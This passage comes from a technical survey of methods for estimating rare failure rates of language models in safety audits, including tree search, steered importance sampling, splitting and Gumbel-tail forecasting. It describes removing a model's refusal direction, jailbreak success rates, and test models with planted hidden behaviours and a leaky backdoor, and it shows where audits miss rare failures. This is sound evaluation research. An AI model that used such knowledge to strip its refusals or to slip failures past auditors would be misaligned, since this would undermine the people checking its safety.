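The tree is too large to explore in full, so the procedure favours branches that look likely to fail. Nazeri and colleagues first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They run these through the target, average its internal activations for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the target's activation space that roughly corresponds to harmful answers. A partial answer scores higher the more probable it is and the more closely its activations match that direction.

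The software then repeatedly takes the partial answer with the highest score, gets the next-token probabilities from the model, and adds the 10 or 20 most probable tokens as new branches. If a branch has failed, the software adds its probability to the running total and stops exploring it. Otherwise, the branch stays in the tree as a candidate. After using half the budget, the software switches to extending the best candidates greedily until they fail or reach 128 tokens.

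The total is a true lower bound because no two counted branches overlap, each probability comes directly from the model, and counting the remaining branches could not lower the total. Steering affects only which branches the software visits. If the software had missed the first branch in the example, the bound would have been 0.03%, which is less useful but still correct. Unlike a bound from sampling, this bound has no confidence level. It depends on the grader, which was a list of forbidden words in six of the seven experiments, and holds only for the temperature and top-k used to compute the probabilities.

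These are results at temperature 1 with a top-k of 10 and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Each row is a different harmful request or model:

| Model | Failures in samples | 95% interval from samples | Lower bound from the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 to 6.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
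| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The method does best in the first row. If the true probability equalled the bound, sampling would need about 2.4 million answers to produce one failure on average. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the tree, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 12 to 70 sampled answers, and any auditor would sample more than that.

The last two rows show how loose the bound can be. In the fourth row, the model failed in 8.6% of the samples, about 20 million times the tree's bound. The search had found a few improbable branches and missed the many phrasings that made up most of the risk. In the third row, allowing 20 tokens per step instead of 10 raised the bound more than ten-billion-fold, to 2 × 10⁻⁷. That increase probably reflects luck in the search more than any change in the model's risk.

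So the bound can disprove a safety claim but cannot prove one. If a developer certified the first model's failure probability on that request as below 10⁻⁷, the bound would show the claim to be false without any statistics. If a developer certified the fourth model's as below 10⁻⁶ because the tree gave a bound of only 4 × 10⁻⁹, the claim would be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

A tree can also help an auditor decide where to sample. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) builds small trees, with at most two branches per step and eight tokens per branch, and uses another model to judge the fragments for harm. Four models gave no harmful greedy answers to 100 harmful requests, but their scores ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Models tended to fail more often in 100 sampled answers on prompts with higher scores, with rank correlations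 between 0.53 and 0.73. The scores are not lower bounds on the failure rate for whole answers, since a fragment that looks harmful after eight tokens may turn into a refusal.

### Bounding the tree from both sides

To support a safety claim, a tree must also account for unexplored branches. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of the complete answers that the grader has passed. Everything else might be a failure, so the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1 minus that sum. Their software always expands the most probable unresolved branch, and they prove that no other order resolves every branch above a given probability with fewer calls to the model.

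In a revised version of the paper, they compare this with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method. Both had to decide whether a prompt's failure probability was above 10%, with the same budget for each of 50 prompts:

| Task and model | One-sided: above / below / undecided | Two-sided: above / below / undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 12 / 0 / 38 | 19 / 10 / 21 |
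| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 13 / 0 / 37 | 18 / 11 / 21 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 6 / 0 / 44 | 8 / 22 / 20 |
| Toxic text, Gemma-3-12B | 20 / 0 / 30 | 47 / 0 / 3 |

The two-sided method can clear a prompt, but only at a threshold of 10% and for answers of at most 32 tokens, and it is far from being able to rule out rare failures. For insecure code on Qwen3-4B, two tenfold reductions in the probability below which the software ignores a branch narrowed the gap between the bounds from 39 to 15 percentage points, but raised the average number of model calls per prompt from about 220 to 6,100. If the gap kept narrowing at the rate of the second reduction, reaching one in a million would take about 25 more reductions, each needing at least five times as many calls as the last.

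Narrower decoding settings make the gap much smaller. At temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, the gap for the same task fell to 1.1 points with about 300 calls, but that was still 10,000 times too wide for a claim of one in a million.

Wadhwa and colleagues also found that 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts changed when they repeated the same analysis, because the served probabilities varied slightly between runs. A bound that is certain for the probabilities in the audit can therefore be wrong in deployment if the probabilities there differ.

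### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence of safety unless the auditor knows its power, which is the chance that it would find the behaviour if the model had it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault. A failed search with 80% power should lower that estimate to about 5%, while one with 10% power should lower it only to about 18%.

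An auditor can measure a search's power by running it on models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked. The most effective auditing tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the target. Some tools that did well on their own failed to help an automated auditor that had to decide how to use them, so tests on planted faults should cover the whole search procedure, not just its parts.

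Even a perfect score on such a test leaves some doubt. If a search exposed all 56 models and each counted as an independent trial, the lower bound on its power would be 94.8% at 95% confidence. But a search may well expose either all or none of the models that share a planted behaviour. With only 14 independent trials, the lower bound drops to 81%.

The planted behaviours must also be as rare and as well hidden as the ones the auditor fears, because catching a fault that occurs in one answer in a hundred does not show that a search can catch one that occurs in one in a million. Goodfire's backdoored model was supposed to produce the planted phrase only when given its trigger, but it also produced the phrase in about 1 of 5,000 ordinary runs, and amplification may have worked because of that leak. Goodfire calls for better test models.

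Different searches also miss different failures. Kapoor and colleagues ran two versions of an automated attack on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 120 times each. The version that used a grader's verdicts to choose its next prompts succeeded in 64% of runs, and the version that used tree scores succeeded in 73%. At least one of them succeeded in 82% of cases. An auditor who had only the first version would have missed the failures that only the second found, in about 18% of cases.

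### Whether optimised prompts matter

A natural objection is that a search can always find some contorted input that breaks a model, and that nobody will ever send it. Rahn and colleagues make this point against methods that optimise single prompts. For a claim about average use, the objection is correct and easy to quantify. If a prompt or category makes up a share w of the traffic and fails at a rate r, then

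P ≥ w × r

A string that turns up once in a trillion messages adds at most 10⁻¹² to the average failure rate, even if it fails every time. A category of conversations can add much more. If one conversation in 100,000 falls into the category and 20% of those fail, the average failure rate is at least 2 in a million, which exceeds a threshold of 10⁻⁶. Searching for categories is therefore the better way to test claims about the average failure rate, provided that the auditor measures the category's failure rate, r, on fresh queries and takes its share of conversations, w, from real traffic.

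The reply to this objection is that users and attackers search too, and w changes once they succeed. Suppose the support agent must never refund an order that does not exist, and the retailer tolerates ten such refunds in 10 million conversations a year. Someone finds a strange message that gets a false refund half the time and posts it on a forum. If 1,000 people copy it, the retailer pays about 500 false refunds, even though the message never appeared in the logs the auditor used to draw test prompts.

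A claim that covers attackers therefore needs a measure other than the average over past traffic. Kapoor and colleagues propose the highest tree score that an attack reaches within a given number of attempts. With 18 published attack formats, the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.004 on plain requests to 0.906, while Mistral-7B's rose from 0.211 to 0.782. Qwen therefore looked riskier than Mistral under attack, despite looking much safer on plain requests.

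## Estimating rates too small to count

Counting failures is an expensive way to estimate a small rate. After k failures the relative error is about 1/√k, so an estimate good to 10% needs about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ that takes about a million runs, which cost $44,000 at 4.4 cents each. At 10⁻⁶ it takes about 100 million runs, which cost $4.4 million. The exact lower bounds from a tree search cost much less, but they can be millions of times below the true rate.

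Engineers and physicists have long used two methods that need less computation. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and corrects for the difference. Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, each fairly likely given the one before. Since 2024, researchers have adapted both methods to language models.

### Sampling from a less safe model

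For a language model, importance sampling uses a second model, the proposal model, that fails more often than the audited one. If q(y) is the probability that the proposal model gives answer y, multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for the failure probability p(x) by q(y) leaves the total unchanged:

p(x) = Σ Pr(y | x) = Σ q(y) · [Pr(y | x) / q(y)], over all failing answers y

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the proposal model. Each failing answer counts as its weight, Pr(y | x) / q(y), and every other answer counts as zero. With n answers from the proposal model, the estimate is therefore

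(1/n) × (sum of the weights of the failing answers)

If the proposal model writes a particular denial 1,000 times as often as the audited model does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. As with reweighting high-temperature samples, the estimate is exactly right on average if the token probabilities are known and the proposal model can produce every failing answer.

In an ideal case, sampling from the proposal model takes far fewer runs than plain sampling. Suppose the true failure rate is 10⁻⁴, half of the proposal model's answers fail, and all failing answers have the same weight, which must then be 2 × 10⁻⁴. Among 500 samples, about 250 will fail, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about 5 million runs for the same precision, 10,000 times as many.

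Angell and colleagues measured a 10- to 20-fold saving in samples over plain runs. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a failure probability of around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 plain runs would have a 95% chance of showing no failures. But if the saving is the same at that rate, the 500 samples are equivalent to only 5,000 to 10,000 plain runs, which would contain between half a failure and one failure on average. The estimate would then give the order of magnitude at best.

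The gains are smaller in practice because the weights are unequal. If a share s of the proposal model's answers fail, and c is the standard deviation of the failing answers' weights divided by their mean, the relative variance of the estimate is

( (1 + c²)/s − 1 ) / n

In the ideal case, s is 0.5 and c is zero. With the same s, a 20-fold saving at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a c of about 16, so a few heavily weighted answers largely determine the result.

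Weights spread out because each one is a product of ratios, one per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 200 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2.8. If that logarithm is normally distributed, 1 + c² is about 3,000, and the saving drops from 10,000-fold to less than twofold. Reasoning models make this harder because the weight must also cover the reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues give the formula for that case but tested only models that answer directly.

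### Building the proposal model

The perfect proposal model would be the audited model restricted to its failing answers. Every weight would then equal the failure rate p(x), so a single sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues approximate it by altering the audited model.

Like Nazeri and colleagues, they subtract average activations for harmless text from those for harmful text, here with 128 requests of each kind. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r associated with refusing. While the model writes, the software removes a share λ of each activation h along that direction:

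h′ = h − λ(r · h)r

Setting λ = 1 removes the refusal direction entirely. A smaller λ produces fewer failures but keeps the proposal model closer to the audited one, so the weights vary less. For flattery and invented facts, the researchers instead add a direction associated with the trait.

The software can bring the altered model closer to the original in two ways. It can mix the two models' probabilities at every token, giving the audited model a share α. No token's ratio can then exceed 1/α, and the mixture can produce anything the audited model can. This bound gives little protection over a long answer, since with α = 0.1 and 200 tokens the weight could still reach 10²⁰⁰. The software can also let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the audited model write the rest. The later ratios are all 1, so only the first few tokens add to the spread of the weights.

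Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the cross-entropy method. They draw answers to a tenth of the requests under random combinations of settings, keep the combination that gives the highest weighted log-probability to the failing answers, and use it for all requests. For every model they tested, this combination had a lower error than the alternatives they tried.

They checked the estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request against 10,000 plain samples. That comparison is weak evidence for the accuracy of estimates far below 10⁻⁴, because it leaves out every request with no failures in the plain samples, and a single failure in 10,000 runs gives a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. The estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the rewording experiment described earlier is almost a thousand times lower than any rate the plain samples could confirm. Another published estimate,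 for Phi-4, is even lower, at 5 × 10⁻¹².

Steering also requires some failing answers, at least for tuning. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this requirement by training the proposal model. They adjust the weights of a copy of the audited model to increase a smooth score that stands in for failure, and penalize the copy for moving away from the original at each token. The software adjusts the penalty according to the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

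Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events whose rates they had estimated independently, some as rare as 10⁻⁹. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted.

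Individual estimates were still rough. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to tell 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵, but not to decide whether a model meets a threshold of 10⁻⁸.

### Failures that the less safe model rarely produces

Suppose the support agent wrongly denies refunds in two ways. It gives a curt denial in 1 of every 100,000 runs and a polite denial that cites an invented policy in 9 of every 100,000, so the total failure probability is 10⁻⁴. Steering produces a proposal model that gives the curt denial in half of its runs but the polite one in only 1 of every 100,000.

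An auditor who draws 500 answers from the proposal model has a 99.5% chance of seeing no polite denials. In that case, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁵, with an apparent error of 4.5%, but the true rate is ten times higher. The measured variance doesn't reveal this underestimate because it comes from the weights of the failures in the sample, which are all equal.

The method is still correct on average because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. About one audit in 200 will include a polite denial, which has a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 1.8%, or 180 times the true rate. But an auditor who runs the procedure only once will probably underestimate the rate.

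No choice of proposal model removes the risk entirely. Every long answer is so improbable on its own that all possible answers can be divided into a million groups, each with a total probability of one in a million under the audited model. If the auditor draws n answers, by whatever method, at least one group will receive n/1,000,000 of them or fewer on average. If the failures are that group, the chance of seeing one is at most n in a million. A claim at 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ therefore needs at least 950,000 answers, unless the auditor knows something about where the failures lie. The clean test, which assumes no such knowledge, needs 3 million.

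Importance sampling needs fewer runs, but it relies on the audited model failing in much the same ways as the less safe one. An auditor can test this assumption by building two proposal models by different methods, such as steering and fine-tuning, and comparing the estimates. A large disagreement means at least one estimate is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both models may miss the same failures. Some plain sampling also helps. In the example, 30,000 plain runs would have a 95% chance of containing a failure, most likely a polite denial.

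### Extrapolating between two models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but avoids weights altogether. At every token, the software blends the raw scores of the two models:

blended score = α × audited model's score + (1 − α) × less safe model's score

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the audited model at α = 1. The auditor measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, fits a straight line to its logarithm against α, and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the audited model's failure rate. This method extrapolates across blends of two models on a fixed prompt, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one.

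For a single choice between a good and a bad token, the log-odds of the bad token lie on an exact straight line, because they are the difference between the two blended scores. When failures are rare, the log-probability almost equals the log-odds, so it is nearly straight too. A straight line isn't guaranteed for whole answers, but the method's developers observed roughly straight lines on Qwen 3 4B for failure rates below 50%. They warn that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

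Their test used 200 standard harmful requests and a version of Qwen 3 4B with its refusal direction removed. They kept the requests on which the original model never complied in 100 runs, then separated those with at least one failure in 100,000 runs from those with none. Each method's score was the chance that it gave a random request from the failing group a higher estimated failure rate than a random request from the other group. Extrapolation matched plain sampling's score while using up to 30 times fewer runs.

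The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts by risk and may not carry over to measuring the rates, because a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would have received the same score. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the version tested drew directly from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights.

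Small errors in the measured rates grow quickly as the line is extended. Suppose 30 of 100 runs fail at α = 0.5 and 3 of 100 fail at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the line reaches 3 in a million at α = 1. Even if the line is straight, chance variation in those two counts alone gives this estimate a standard error of roughly a factor of 18 in either direction. Runs at more blends would reduce this error.

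Like importance sampling, extrapolation can miss kinds of failure that don't appear in the samples. With the support agent, the blends that fail often enough to measure would show only curt denials. The line would fit their failure rates well but give an estimate of about 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too low, and the good fit would make the auditor more confident in it.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

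Splitting needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. The auditor makes 1,000 runs and sets a bar that the best 100 of them clear. The next stage consists of 1,000 new runs that all clear this bar, which the software makes by varying the 100 survivors. The best 100 of these set a higher bar, and so on until the runs reach the failure. The estimate is the product of the shares that clear each bar:

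10⁻⁶ = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10

With 1,000 independent runs per stage, each share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over six stages, the variances add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, while this method uses 6,000.

In practice the new runs are not independent, because they descend from the same 100 survivors. If 1,000 of them are only as informative as 100 independent runs, the error rises to about 73%. The method also depends heavily on the score. If a support agent seems helpful until it denies a refund, its score gives no early sign of the failure, so the software may discard runs that would have failed.

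### Splitting partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to answers in progress. The software starts, say, 1,000 answers to one prompt, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After every few tokens, it sorts the partial answers into bins by how likely they seem to lead to failure, then adjusts the bins to hold similar numbers of answers. If a high-risk bin has four answers but should hold 200, the software replaces the four with 200 copies that share their total weight of 0.004, so each has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. In crowded bins, it discards some answers and gives their weight to the rest. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that failed.

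Every token comes from the audited model at its own settings, so there is no proposal model to build. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any choice of bins. Bad bins only make it noisier, though the effect can be large. In their main experiment, a 33-million-parameter story model wrote a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000, and each estimate used 14,336 samples:

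| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, bins from activations, then toxicity score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, bins from toxicity score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Steered importance sampling | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |

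The last efficiency figure comes from applying Liu and colleagues' formula to the results they report for Angell and colleagues' method. By that figure, importance sampling did worse than plain sampling in this test. A rival team ran the comparison on a tiny model, so the result does not refute the 10- to 20-fold saving, but it shows that the saving depends on the task. Even the best version of Weighted Ensemble had a standard deviation larger than the rate it was estimating.

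Liu and colleagues emphasise average errors of 1% to 4% for their better versions, compared with 35% for steered importance sampling. But these are averages over 40 runs, and with this much spread each is uncertain by at least a quarter, so the differences could easily be luck.

Weighted Ensemble has a more convincing advantage when the auditor changes the definition of a failure after the test. In another experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the same samples. The estimate from steered importance sampling was 58% too low, because its proposal model was built for the old definition. The estimates from the three versions of Weighted Ensemble with activation-based bins were within about 2% of the true rate.

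*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples whole answers instead. It uses a Markov chain, a random walk that repeatedly alters an answer and accepts or rejects each change, with a bias towards high scores. It then combines walks with different amounts of bias and calculates confidence intervals by resampling the results. When Yang and colleagues tested this method on events with known rates, it found no failures when the rate was below about 10⁻⁵. Small changes to an answer may never lead to a failure that looks very different from ordinary answers.

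### Splitting prompts, with no access to the model's internals

An auditor of a commercial model often sees only its answers. RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only those answers because it applies splitting to the prompts. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small open model to turn them into a 40-token prompt for the audited model. To vary a surviving prompt, it changes the numbers slightly and keeps the new prompt if the answer still meets the threshold.

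Eshra and colleagues scored runaway answers, which waste computing power, by length or repetition. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 produced at least 20,000 tokens for an estimated 1.3% of the study's prompts. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort was about 3 in 10,000, based on 3,700 queries. The researchers compared the method with plain sampling in four other cases, and each time the average of five estimates fell within the plain-sampling interval. They make no claim about the method's accuracy at much lower rates.

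These rates describe strange prompts that no customer would send. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, and replacing the small model that generates the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts rather than as deployment rates. An auditor could use the same staged approach on realistic prompts, but would need a way to vary them without leaving the distribution the certificate covers.

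### A bound that points the wrong way

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, take the score from a grader's internal activations. They use known failures and known good answers to find a direction that separates the two groups, and they score each new answer by its position along it. An answer can score highly without being a failure, so they correct the estimated rate of high scores:

failure rate = rate of high scores × (share of high scorers that fail) / (share of failures that score highly)

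Both shares come from labelled examples and do not transfer between kinds of attack. Reusing the shares from one kind of attack on another gave an error of about 42%, compared with 2.9% when the researchers measured them again.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is no more than 1/δ times the true rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore at least a twentieth of the estimate. This is only a lower bound on the true rate. An estimate of zero would satisfy it however dangerous the model was, so the guarantee cannot support a certificate.

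The reported accuracy is also weak evidence about rare failures. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 2.6% for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, at rates as low as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. But the attacks in their data succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the low rates come from multiplying those success rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. The reference rates were also uncertain by about 28%.

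### Greedy outputs over random inputs

Research on language models began with randomness in the inputs rather than in the decoding. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, considered a model that decodes greedily on random inputs. They called the problem of estimating the share of inputs that fail "low probability estimation".

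They studied failures simple enough to check. A "failure" was the model choosing one particular token as its next output, on inputs drawn from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. They ran three small models, with one, two and four layers, on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs per distribution, and selected tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

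Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs. One used gradients to sample helpful input tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other used a Markov chain, which could also find helpful combinations of tokens.

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolate into its tail. The more elaborate one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 model calls yield about 4.3 billion. The method works well only if the two parts are independent, and being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that.

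Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. An estimate that does not require such an input could help developers train a model against failures that no search has found.

### How the choice of error measure changes the ranking

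To compare methods, a researcher has to decide how bad each error is. For a true rate r and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss gives a tenfold underestimate the same score at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹, and likewise for a tenfold overestimate, but it penalises underestimates more. A tenfold underestimate scores 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and methods that search for rare inputs often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates. An auditor cannot do this, because the true rate is what they are trying to estimate.

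Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the loss with a more general one:

∫ (t − r) / (t + ε)ᵅ dt, from t = r to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so researchers can now score all the raw estimates. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. The two are penalised about equally when α is 1.5, and the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss when α is 2 and ε is 0.

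They also introduced an estimator that applies splitting to activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations just before the model's output layer. Its score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails the highest-ranked other token, and successive stages raise that margin until the target token ranks first. Because the estimator works directly on activations, it doesn't need to find a text that triggers the failure.

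On the same benchmark, the best method depended on the loss. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, activation splitting did best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did best, because it tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

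An auditor should usually prefer the loss that penalizes underestimates, because an underestimate could lead to the release of an unsafe model. But an estimator that tends to overestimate on a benchmark may still underestimate for a particular model. Parulekar and Liu call their estimator a diagnostic, not a certification. The fitted distribution may have the wrong tail, and some of the activations the software reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The reference rates are also noisy at the low end of the range, because 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four events at a rate of 10⁻⁹.

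### Choosing a method

These methods are more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If importance sampling suggests a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ on a common prompt, the auditor can confirm it with tens of thousands of plain runs and skip the much larger zero-failure test for a rate of 10⁻⁶, which the model would almost certainly fail. A very low estimate is weaker evidence, because an overlooked kind of failure would produce the same result. Only plain sampling gives an upper bound without assumptions about where the failures lie.

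| Method | Access needed | Range checked | What it yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | Answers only | Any rate the budget allows | Estimate and upper bound |
| Steered importance sampling | Model weights | Down to about 10⁻⁴ | Estimate |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights and training | Down to 10⁻⁹, on artificial events | Estimate |
| Logit path extrapolation | Token scores of two models | Ranking of prompts only, against 100,000 runs each | Estimate |
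| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to continue partial answers; activations for the best bins | Down to about 10⁻⁵, on a very small model | Estimate |
| RARETRAP | Answers only | Four comparisons with plain sampling; estimates reach about 10⁻⁴ | Estimate, for synthetic prompts |
| SCARCE | Grader's activations and labelled failures | Attack success rates of 5% to 25%, then rescaled | Estimate and a loose lower bound |
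| Wu and Hilton's four methods | Model weights | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, on models of one to four layers | Estimate, for greedy decoding |
| Splitting in activation space | Activations and output layer | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, on the same models | Estimate, for greedy decoding |

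## Forecasting from a small test to full deployment

An auditor who has estimated the failure probabilities of 1,000 prompts still does not know how often the worst prompt in a million will fail. The highest failure probability in a collection never falls as prompts are added, and the riskiest of a million prompts is almost always worse than the riskiest of a thousand. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 fails half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these prompts, while a deployment with a million prompts will contain about ten.

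Jones and colleagues forecast how much higher the worst prompt's failure probability will be in deployment than in the test. They estimate the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A random set of n prompts contains about one prompt above that level, so the level is a natural forecast for the worst of them. If n is much larger than the number of test prompts, the auditor has to extrapolate.

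### A straight line through the ten riskiest prompts

The auditor first converts each test prompt's failure probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score is −2.22 when p is 10⁻⁴, −1.93 when p is 10⁻³ and 0.37 when p is one half. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, so any forecast of the score converts back to a probability of at most 1.

The auditor then takes the ten highest scores and notes how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score counts as a 1-in-1,001 event, the second highest as 2 in 1,001, and so on. If S(ψ) is the share of all prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

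log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten points gives a and b. One prompt in n scores above the level Q(n), so S is 1/n there, and

−log n = a·Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with −b in place of +b. The slip is probably confined to the text, because the printed version gives absurd forecasts, as the example below shows. Converting the score back into a probability gives

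−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same fraction every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that the top 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so it shrinks by a quarter per tenfold increase. (Two points are enough to show the arithmetic.)

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Forecast for the worst prompt |
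| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 29% |

Here a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. With the wrong sign on b, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 99% instead of 2%.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the highest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues choose one of these, the Gumbel, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name. They choose it by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as computing power grows. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern.

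That makes the line worth trying but does not prove that it holds. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve also approaches a Gumbel shape, yet the tail of a bell curve is not straight on this plot. An auditor therefore cannot tell from theory whether the line will continue over the range they need.

### Three forecasts from one line

The table forecasts the worst-query risk, which is the highest failure probability among n prompts. The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold. The auditor finds the n at which the line's forecast equals the threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. In the example, about 1 prompt in 6.6 million fails more than 10% of the time.

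The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts runs once. To forecast it, the software simulates a deployment by drawing n failure probabilities at random. It takes common values from the test results and values too rare to appear in the test from the line, then combines them using the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure.

The aggregate risk can be high even if every prompt looks fairly safe. In the example, the top 1% of prompts alone create about a 42% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 uses, although the worst prompt would fail only about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments.

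### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

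For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which they call the log-normal method. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so that 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | What counted as a failure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | One fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | One key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | One fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

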